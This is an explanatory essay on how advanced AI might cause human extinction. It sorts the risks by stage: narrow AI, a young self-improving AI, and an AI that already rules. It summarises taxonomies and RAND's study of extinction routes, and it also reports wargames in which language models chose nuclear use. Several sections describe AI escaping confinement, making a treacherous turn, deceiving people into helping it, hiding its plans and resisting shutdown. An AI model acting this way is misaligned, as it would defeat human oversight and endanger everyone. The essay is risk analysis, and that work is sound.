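# How advanced AI could cause human extinction: before self-improvement, during take-off and after takeover

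## What does it mean to sort AI extinction risks by stage?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the hypothesis that advanced AI could kill every human being, or help people to do so. An early part of the reasoning came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) follows the idea into the 2000s, when speculation began to turn into a research field. Much of the case still depends on two arguments from that period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very capable AI need not have decent aims. Steve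 Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to stay switched on, gather resources and resist changes to its aims. Together, these arguments imply that an AI could kill people without hating them, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

In 2023 leading scientists and AI executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Critch and Russell, 2023, *TASRA*). Many people still ask how AI could cause extinction, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a set of answers. A good answer depends on when the disaster happens, because an AI that only does what its users ask is dangerous in different ways from one that has escaped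 its developers or one that already runs the world.

### The vocabulary

Extinction means the death of every human being. A collapse of civilisation that leaves any survivors does not count. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that extinction needs its own argument because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an enormous disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

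Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, whether or not people survive. It could happen without a sudden disaster, and people might live comfortably under it.

Narrow AI is strong in some domains but cannot improve itself or act competently in every domain. Recursive self-improvement begins when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and it is called hard if it takes weeks or months and soft if it takes years. Developers meanwhile keep the system in confinement, meaning the computers, permissions and network limits within which it runs. The treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak begins to act against its developers.

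An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it is superior enough to all its rivals to take control of the world. Takeover is the point at which one or more AIs hold power that humans can no longer take back. Some writers include human extinction in the term. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), for example, uses "takeover catastrophe" for an AI doing something akin to taking over the world and killing everyone. Takeover and extinction are better treated separately, since an AI could take power and leave people alive, or kill them while it is still trying to take power. An AI in control of the world is a ruling AI, which much of the literature calls a singleton.

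A ruling AI's goal system determines which outcomes it works towards, and so what it does with its power. Omohundro had in mind instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal.

### From a map to a timeline

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, published a map of AI failures in July 2015. He sorted them by the stage AI has reached when it fails: before it starts to improve itself, during its rise, and after it has taken over. Most of the entries came from earlier writers, chiefly Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. At the time, Turchin thought extinction before self-improvement was unlikely. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cited the map within months.

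*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts risks along a timeline of three stages, each with sub-stages. It counts the end of civilisation as well as extinction as a catastrophe, so some of the risks it lists, such as mass unemployment, would not necessarily kill everyone. Turchin wrote it with David Denkenberger of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that plans for food supply after global catastrophes. The journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in May 2018.

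| Stage | Sub-stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Current narrow AI | Systems that play games or drive cars and do not improve themselves |
| Narrow AI | Robotic brains | Systems with some language and other skills, in cars, military drones and home robots |
| Young AI | Seed AI | The earliest self-improvement, probably with human help |
| Young AI | Treacherous turn | The AI starts to act against its developers |
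| Young AI | Jailed AI | The AI has turned but remains in confinement |
| Young AI | Hidden AI | The AI has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over |
| Mature AI | Singleton AI | The AI rules the Earth |
| Mature AI | Galactic AI | The AI has spread far beyond the Earth |

The new element is the middle stage, young AI, which Turchin and Denkenberger define as a self-improving AI slightly above human level. People can still stop it, so it must fight for its survival. They accept that some sub-stages might never happen and that the progression from seed AI onwards could take anywhere from weeks to years. The order of the stages does not depend on their dates, which come from a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061.

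Sorting by stage assumes that one AI crosses the threshold of self-improvement and quickly outpaces the others. Turchin and Denkenberger treat this as a baseline and discuss departures from it, including several AIs rising together and an AI that merges with a state. The boundary between narrow and young AI is also less clear than the table suggests. Burden and colleagues describe language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, as surprisingly general compared with other AI systems. A system can therefore have broad skills without being able to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger partly anticipated this. They discuss human-level AI that does not improve itself alongside the risks of narrow AI, although their table of risks lists human-level AI as young. Self-improvement distinguishes the two stages more than breadth of skill does.

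### Whose agency causes the disaster

The 2018 scheme sorts risks by time and by agency, meaning whose decisions or mistakes cause the catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger began by distinguishing "errors" (accidents) from "terrors" (the acts of people who want to kill everyone). They added people who accept a small chance of a huge disaster for private gain, such as a company owner who puts profit ahead of safety. They also added disasters that no single party chooses, as when rivals in an arms race each act sensibly but together produce a result none of them wanted.

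AI complicates this list because it gradually becomes an agent itself. The scheme therefore includes risks from an AI's own bugs, from an AI whose goals do not match human values, from one that has misread those values, and from one that faithfully serves malevolent people. The last group of risks involves no agency. It includes a system whose advice looks good but proves ruinous, and the absence of AI, where people die of something that a powerful AI could have prevented.

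These two axes were chosen for practical reasons. The level of AI power roughly indicates how long there is to prepare, and the seat of agency shows whether a defence should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI. Most real accidents have causes at several levels. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, where the safety driver was not watching the road and the software was not good enough at recognising pedestrians. They still think that most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it.

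### What the scheme claims

Turchin and Denkenberger's central claim is that a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power. Narrow AI depends on people, so the danger lies in who uses it and what machinery it controls. Young AI is short of both power and time. At this stage, they argue, a paperclip maximiser and a truly benevolent AI would behave almost alike, because both would have to survive before they could pursue their final goals. The benevolent one might choose a gentler route, but only if that did not endanger its eventual success. Once an AI rules, it no longer faces these constraints, and its goal system determines what happens to people.

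This argument is conceptual, and Turchin and Denkenberger's table of examples cannot confirm it because they chose the examples. For instance, every case they list under human error, human terror or human risk-taking is in the rows for narrow AI, but a government could also give a disastrous order to a human-level system.

It also follows that no single safeguard covers every case. Alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human values, does not protect against a computer virus that an army has built to do as much damage as possible. Catching hackers does not help against an AI that already rules. A ban on AI would leave other threats in place and might remove a tool for dealing with them. This is the safest claim in the paper, because it requires only two real dangers that call for different defences.

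Turchin and Denkenberger also estimate that the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, reaches global power. They expect risk to fall after that because a late breakdown of the ruling AI seems improbable to them. This is thin support, since breakdown is only one of the dangers they list for the last stage, which also includes the paperclip maximiser. They leave the relative probability of the various risks to future work, so their placement of the peak is a judgement.

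### Sorting by cause instead

Most other schemes sort the risks by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several of them, with headings such as malicious use, competitive races, organisational failure and rogue AI, and calls the choice of categories fairly subjective.

A matrix by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts the ways an AI can become dangerous by cause and timing. There are four causes: someone makes it dangerous on purpose, someone makes a mistake, something in the environment interferes, or the AI changes itself. Each can occur before or after deployment. A hacker who reverses one sign in a medical AI's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases, falls under "on purpose, after deployment". A cosmic ray that flips a critical bit in the same machine falls under "environment, after deployment".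 Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice was the worst case because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used his matrix as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

His two periods resemble Turchin's stages, but they are based on when the AI acquired its fault, while the 2018 timeline is based on how powerful the AI is when disaster strikes. Decades could pass between the fault and the disaster. Critch and Russell raise a different objection: the matrix assumes that a system's creators share one intention, but there may be no such intention where many AIs from many makers interact.

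Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to avoid the problem. The first question is whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If not, the omnicide (their word for the killing of all or almost all humans) was unintentional. If so, the next question is whose intent it was: a state's, an institution's, an individual's or the AI's own. A scenario that fits several branches goes in the earliest one. An intent to kill only some people is enough if nearly everyone then dies, much as criminal law treats bystanders who die in a deliberate killing.

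They wrote a story for each branch:

- Nobody intends any deaths, but machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland and most people starve.
- States hand border defence to drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and one violation sets off the next until the war is global.
- A robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, having kept the vaccine for its staff.
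- A group that wants humanity gone rehearses the attack in simulated worlds until the plan works.
- AIs seize power, build an economy that has no need of people, and harvest the living world for materials.

The tree covers every possible omnicide, because every killing is either intended or not. It leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, where people die out but nobody kills them. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can be complete but worthless, such as one that sorts all risks by whether they strike on a prime-numbered day of the month. They consider a classification useful if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

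### One pandemic at three stages

An engineered pandemic is a good case for that test because it could happen at any stage. Whether a disease could kill every person is a separate question.

Suppose a doomsday cult has a narrow AI that is skilled at biology. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine someone using such a system to create many dangerous viruses and start several pandemics at once. The people intend to kill and the AI does exactly what they want, so more obedient AI would make matters worse. The useful safeguards are the same as for any bioterrorist: strict control over equipment and software, monitoring of groups that talk of ending humanity, and vaccines. Turchin and Denkenberger also regard superintelligent AI, meaning AI far above human ability, as the best hope of restraining thousands of potential biohackers, so a long delay in building it carries its own risk.

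The same disease could also come from an AI that has escaped and is hiding. The AI isn't hostile to anyone, but its former owners may be hunting it, perhaps with a copy of itself, and other teams may be about to switch on rivals. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a young AI in this position has to rely on crude methods, and a fairly simple bioweapon is among those within its reach. Killing the people who build AIs would stop new competitors from appearing. But the AI may also have a reason not to kill everyone, because it may need human labour until it has machines of its own. Watching for cults is almost useless against this threat unless the AI recruits one. The defences that matter are reliable confinement, tests that expose a treacherous turn early, and the means to find and shut down a runaway system while it is still weak. Vaccines still have some value, since an AI at this stage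 can be defeated.

A ruling AI would have no such hurry and no current rival. It might still release the disease as a precaution, because people left alone could one day build a second AI. Critch and Tsimerman's tree would class both this and the escaped AI's attack as intentional killing by AI, yet the defences against them have almost nothing in common. Nobody can confine or switch off a system that already holds irreversible power, and it could answer each new vaccine with another pathogen. People would have to rely on its goal system, and therefore on work finished before the takeover. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest the modest aim of having the AI place at least a small positive value on humanity's survival.

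They also describe a ruling AI that forbids people to build AI but otherwise ignores them. If a human group then released the pathogen, everyone else would lack the AI systems that might have contained it. This case belongs with the cult if risks are sorted by intent, but with mature AI if they are sorted by stage. The remedy would have been a ruling AI that either protected people or let them protect themselves.

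## What would it take to kill every human being?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy, published a study of how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote the report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. He explained it to general readers in an article for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

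The researchers hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining three hazards that many people regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each one, they worked out what an AI would have to do and whether anyone would survive. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

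A hypothesis like this is easier to refute than to confirm, because one good scenario is enough to refute it, while the failure of three doesn't rule out a fourth that nobody has thought of. "Conclusively" is also a demanding standard, since a scenario could be quite plausible and still not meet it.

### Three ways it might happen

Nuclear war was the weakest candidate. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer's team concluded that firing all of them would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Smoke from the fires would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but there would be less of it than there was ash from the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints", as quoted in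 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The asteroid comparison is the weakest of these points, because a smaller disaster could still kill everybody. However, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey, reports that some scholars think people would survive even an impact of that size. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Other modellers expect less smoke and fewer deaths. He agrees with RAND that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's response to any later threat.

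Natural epidemics have killed huge numbers of people, including an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how one could end the species by itself. Engineered diseases might be worse. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that AI could help to spread it around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach them separately. The team could neither establish that this was likely nor rule it out. Other specialists disagree widely about engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one assessment that calls the chance of extinction "extremely low" and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that puts the risk for the coming century as high as 1 in 30.

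Ordinary climate change did not meet the standard either, since people could move as far as the poles if they had to. Deliberate heating could meet it, because industry can produce gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. The RAND team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what part AI would play. If people could do it without AI, the scenario shows that humanity is vulnerable, but not that AI makes it more so. AI might help most with secrecy, because the producers would have to evade international monitoring until they finished.

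The hypothesis therefore did less well than the article's subtitle might suggest with its claim that "a little math" will show extinction "wouldn't be that easy". One scenario failed as a route to extinction, one remained undecided and one may have refuted the hypothesis. The team was more confident that none of the three could happen by accident. Somebody or something would have to want everyone dead, and would still face severe obstacles.

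### The arithmetic of two plagues

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave one in 10,000, or 820,000 people, which is the basis of RAND's figure of more than 800,000 survivors. If a second pathogen were just as deadly and its effects were independent of the first, it would leave about 80 of those 820,000 people, and a third such pathogen would probably leave nobody.

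But the effects would not be independent. Some people survive a pandemic because their bodies resist the disease, and others because they never catch it. Resistance to one disease may not protect against another, but a remote community that avoids contact can escape both. Suppose that one in ten of the 820,000 survivors were alive because they had been isolated. The second pathogen would kill all but about 74 of the other 738,000 and none of the 82,000 isolated people. Even if only one survivor in a hundred had been isolated, about 8,200 would remain. Adding more pathogens would not lower these numbers much, because they would not reach the isolated people either.

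Isolation isn't permanent. Hunger might drive people out of hiding, and the disorder after the first pandemic might make the second deadlier among those it reached. Vermeer's team also accepted that a capable adversary might combine different kinds of attack, so that each would need to kill fewer people. For example, people sheltering from disease would still be vulnerable if the planet became too hot to survive.

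### How few people could start again

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals with a specified chance of lasting for a specified time. In 1980 the geneticist Franklin proposed that an effective population of at least 50 is needed to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. Many conservationists still use this rule. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters, reports that some biologists want to double both numbers, while others defend the originals.

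An effective population is smaller than a head count. It is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one, in which some individuals never breed and others have many young. The effective number averaged about a tenth of the head count across 102 species, according to research cited in *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*. Franklin's figures therefore correspond to roughly 500 and 5,000 living individuals. The ecologist Traill and his colleagues reached the same two totals by simulating 1,198 species, as reported in American Scientist's *A Magic Number?*

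RAND's minimum of "a few thousand people" fits these figures. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether civilisational collapse would lead to extinction, used a lower range of 100 to 1,000. She pointed out that a population below the minimum could still survive, since inbreeding makes inherited illness more common but does not necessarily cause extinction. Her example was the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, whom she traced to only 350 people. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* gives a larger effective population size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations, starting about a thousand years ago. That is still a small group, but its members lived among much larger populations, unlike the survivors of a civilisational collapse.

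Research on spaceflight suggests that the starting number of people may matter less than how they manage births afterwards. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a planet around the nearest star. With a crew of 98, every voyage succeeded. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half ended in extinction. But the crew of 98 depended on rules that adjusted births each year to the number of people aboard. When the rules fixed the average at two children per woman and limited childbearing to a few years of life, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

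Those two crew sizes came from the anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith. *World ships* (2020) explains that Moore had in mind small groups that could move to new territory after a local disaster, whereas Smith pictured a sealed ship with nowhere else to go. Smith is more hopeful about Earth, and told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries. His estimate would apply after a plague that left the land intact, but a badly overheated planet would be more like the ship.

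### From survival to recovery

A group of survivors large enough to reproduce would still need food. Rodriguez thinks that leftover food and supplies would keep many survivors alive for between a year and a decade, during which they could learn to farm or fish. Some might not learn in time. Well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find food there. But between 1 and 2 billion people are probably subsistence farmers already, and many of them would not need to learn.

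She thought extinction within about a generation would still be "fairly unlikely" after a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity, wrecked much of its infrastructure and temporarily disrupted the climate. She guessed that it would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. RAND's 800,000 survivors are well above that range, while the 8,200 isolated survivors of two plagues are near the bottom of it.

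Part of her reasoning is a calculation. If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *p*ⁿ. If 8 million survivors are split into 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they are split into 80 groups of 100,000 with the same odds, it is about 45%.

The assumption that each group's survival is independent is again the weak point, but here it makes human survival look too likely. A drought in one region may spare groups elsewhere, but a change in the whole atmosphere would affect them all. If there is a 10% chance of something that kills every group at once, the risk of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this problem and deliberately left out second catastrophes. The RAND report warns that a much smaller population would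 be more vulnerable to the next disaster. An AI that hunted survivors would be worse still, because it could look for the groups that had escaped everything else.

Her estimates are best read as informed guesses. She called the work a first step, and based one part of it on five to ten hours of research in popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. There is little other research to rely on. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for this subject.

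### Four capabilities

Because a first blow would probably leave survivors, Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to finish the job:

- **The objective.** It would have to aim at human extinction, since they found no plausible way to reach it unintentionally in their three scenarios.
- **Control of physical systems.** It would need command of the machinery that creates the danger, such as weapons or factories.
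- **Human help and concealment.** It would have to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and hide its plan until it was too late to stop.
- **The ability to carry on without people.** As society collapsed, the power stations and data centres that keep an AI running would lose their staff, but the AI would still have survivors to find.

The team held that an AI would fail without all four. They also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

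The first requirement, that the AI aims to cause extinction, is the most open to dispute. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would not have that aim, and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks an AI's indifference to human survival might be enough. RAND's team started with ways to kill everyone and worked out what each would require, so it had little reason to examine deaths that were a side effect of something else.

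The fourth requirement may also be unnecessary in some scenarios. The Sociable's account gives three minimum requirements for deliberate heating: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective. The greenhouse gases last for centuries, so the damage could continue after the AI had stopped working. An AI using disease, however, would have to keep acting after the first wave.

All four describe an AI working largely on its own. A group of people who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective and use AI as a tool. Sienicki and Sienicki list conditions for autonomous AI risk, including access to outside systems and the ability to persist. They do not treat the list as a universal checklist, because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The list also includes weak safeguards, so the outcome depends partly on the defenders.

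### An AI with time to spare

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that an AI need not kill everyone at once. The AI could first take control, which requires far fewer deaths, and then cause extinction by any means over any length of time. The group's example was the 1940 German bombing of Rotterdam, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population.

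The example shows how few deaths it may take to force a surrender, but the death toll understates the force the Dutch faced. A German army had already invaded, and Dutch commanders had good reason to expect more bombing. An AI would need to make a comparably credible threat against many governments instead of one. The objection therefore depends on an AI first winning power.

If the AI did win, isolation would lose much of its protective value over time. A hidden community with a 99% chance of escaping discovery each year would have about a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of staying hidden for a thousand years. A ruling AI might not even need to find everyone if it could prevent births. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculated that if births stopped altogether and society collapsed, the last people could die around 2089. Sienicki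 and Sienicki caution that losing the ability to reproduce is not yet extinction, and that getting from one to the other requires further biological and technological assumptions. An AI that kept control for decades would have a good chance of making those assumptions hold.

One reader of the reply complained that it moved the goalposts, because RAND had chosen to study techniques of extinction, not loss of control. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion that extinction would be very hard for an AI, since an AI that already ruled would face few of the obstacles RAND identified. The Observatory's argument also has a gap. The Observatory says extinction would follow "if desired", but an AI in control wouldn't necessarily want it.

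The Observatory also asked why a very capable AI would confine itself to three familiar hazards. Researchers can't test methods that nobody has thought of, so this objection weakens RAND's reassurance without providing evidence of a particular danger. RAND's standard also excludes outcomes that many people fear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people in the AI industry use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Evidence that some people would survive does not address the second group's concerns.

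### What each stage could supply

| Capability | Narrow AI | Young AI | Ruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | Comes from its users | Possible, but it may still need people | Depends on its goal system |
| Control of physical systems | Whatever its users can reach | Partial | Extensive |
| Human help and concealment | Users help, and must hide their own plans | Essential | Much less important |
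| Carrying on without people | Very limited | Doubtful | Possible, with time to prepare |

A ruling AI comes closest to having all four. It could keep people working until machines replaced them, and it would have little reason to hide once nobody could take its power back. The main uncertainty is whether it would want people dead.

An early AI would face a practical difficulty in killing everyone, because it may still need human labour even if it is good at deception and gains access to some machinery. Its best chance of causing extinction might be to gain power first and decide what to do about people afterwards.

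To kill everyone, narrow AI would need a human group to provide the objective, physical access and secrecy. Those people would also be among the victims, and a narrow system is unlikely to hunt down the last survivors once the group is dead. The group would therefore have to start a process that could reach everyone and continue without them until no one was left.

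## Could AI cause extinction before it can improve itself?

Turchin and Denkenberger describe four ways narrow AI could suddenly cause a global catastrophe, through human malice or error: AI helps someone make pathogens, an adaptive computer virus disables the machines that keep people alive, an automated system starts a nuclear war, or swarms of armed drones kill on a vast scale. Turchin and Denkenberger also list slower routes, in which automation displaces people.

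*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that misuse of AI is dangerous because AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what once took a team of experts. But each of the four routes has several bottlenecks, and AI helps overcome some far more than others.

### Pathogens

A doomsday cult or a lone attacker would have to design several viruses with AI's help, make them in a laboratory and release them together. The laboratory work may also become easier to automate. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger cited a machine, presented by the geneticist Craig Venter, that could already "print" a flu virus without human help.

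Few people have a motive to kill everyone. Anyone who hopes to survive such an attack has to protect some people in advance, as the robotics company does with its private vaccine in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The attack would cause extinction only if the attackers were willing to die with everyone else, as a doomsday cult might be, or if their own protection failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the laboratory step. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had a fully equipped laboratory in which to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus causes no known disease. Nobody taught the participants the methods. About half could search the internet but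 not use AI. The rest could also use the leading language models of the time, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success becomes less likely) to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

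The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a hard task. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

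The chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable beginners to do a virologist's work, and we can't assume the same of later models. Lack of expertise, however, may not be the main obstacle to causing extinction. The novices did not have to find the materials or set up the laboratory, and making a known virus is much easier than making several new ones that are both lethal and contagious. Even if AI supplied all the missing laboratory knowledge, the diseases would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, which was a difficulty in RAND's scenario.

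### Computer viruses that adapt

The kind of virus Turchin and Denkenberger have in mind would lack general intelligence, but it would need to model the world well enough to adapt to many types of hardware and use language well enough to trick people into installing it. In 2018, they imagined a future virus that would scan someone's email and write a message that looked like part of an existing conversation. Language models now write such messages easily.

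A state is most likely to build such a weapon. Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was one, and a more capable successor aimed at one enemy's infrastructure could accidentally spread across the world. Criminals might also build one. Turchin and Denkenberger describe ransomware that uses the money it extorts to pay people to install it elsewhere and add new abilities. It could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending one, since each helper would only be working for a fee.

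Such a virus could kill people in two ways. It could turn machines into weapons, for example by crashing aircraft into nuclear power stations or making factories release toxic chemicals. Turchin and Denkenberger say this may cause extinction if the attack captures billions of sophisticated and fairly independent robots, but the world does not have that many such robots. The virus could also turn machines off, leaving people without food, heating and medicine. They expect this to cause famine and the collapse of technological civilisation, but losing the world's computers would affect the billion or more people who live by subsistence farming much less than city-dwellers.

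The attack would also have to succeed almost everywhere before anyone reacted. If adaptive viruses arrive gradually, antivirus companies can prepare and people can disconnect the most vulnerable systems. A synchronised surprise attack would remove that protection. Even then, a computer virus, unlike a disease, needs machines with electricity, so one that permanently brought down the power supply would soon disable itself and could not go on to find survivors.

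### Nuclear command

Early-warning systems give leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, so planners make most of the decisions in advance. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer errors have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick human intervention prevented a war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. If AI made such judgments instead, or left people less time to make them, a false alarm could lead to a launch.

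The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision late in the cold war, when it deployed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. It was only semi-automatic, because a few human operators remained part of it. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, knew of no state that had handed launch decisions to AI. Since then, seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their list omits Israel and North Korea.

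These promises cover only one of the six dangers that Maas and colleagues identify. AI could also:

- speed up a conflict until leaders have no time to check what they are told
- fail in supporting systems, such as the electricity grid, on which nuclear command depends
- fill the information around a crisis with convincing falsehoods
- help hackers to break into the command system itself
- track an enemy's submarines so well that a first strike looks winnable

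In all five, a human could still give the order. Better software would also not necessarily mean fewer mistakes overall. Maas and colleagues point out that adding automated parts, even safety devices, can make a system harder to understand and lead its operators to trust it too much.

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, both sides sent nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more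 aggressive one, and both times this turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and had them choose from a short list of options, producing about 380,000 questions and answers in total. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of those answers chose threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

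Whether a model recommends a nuclear strike can depend as much on the wording and setting of the prompt as on the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country in an academic game. The opponent could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. In the version where the country was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%.

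These percentages don't measure what a model would do in a real crisis. The players knew of no real victims, and Touchent chose the game format partly because several models refuse when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The experiments do show that the advice is unstable. An official who consulted a model once, in one phrasing, couldn't know whether a second try would have produced the opposite answer.

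Bad advice could therefore plausibly lead to war without anyone wanting a catastrophe, but the war probably wouldn't cause extinction. Maas and colleagues cite a projection that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would cut American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years and put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation, though other scientists dispute the climate models. They also report analyses in which humanity survives even an extreme nuclear war, and RAND likewise thought there would probably be survivors.

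### Drone armies

In 2017 a widely shared film, *Slaughterbots*, showed small drones that recognised people and killed them with explosives. Terrorists might use such weapons, but states are the more serious threat because they can build them in bulk. Two rival states might race to build swarms and then go to war by accident, or a robotic army might act on a mistaken command. Turchin and Denkenberger think there are fewer barriers to escalation with drones than with nuclear weapons, partly because an attacker could stay anonymous and let someone else take the blame.

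In Critch and Tsimerman's story, border drones follow fixed rules for retaliation. Politicians who try to loosen the rules look weak, and the drones can keep fighting while the people behind them die. But the war kills only "almost all humans", which falls short of extinction.

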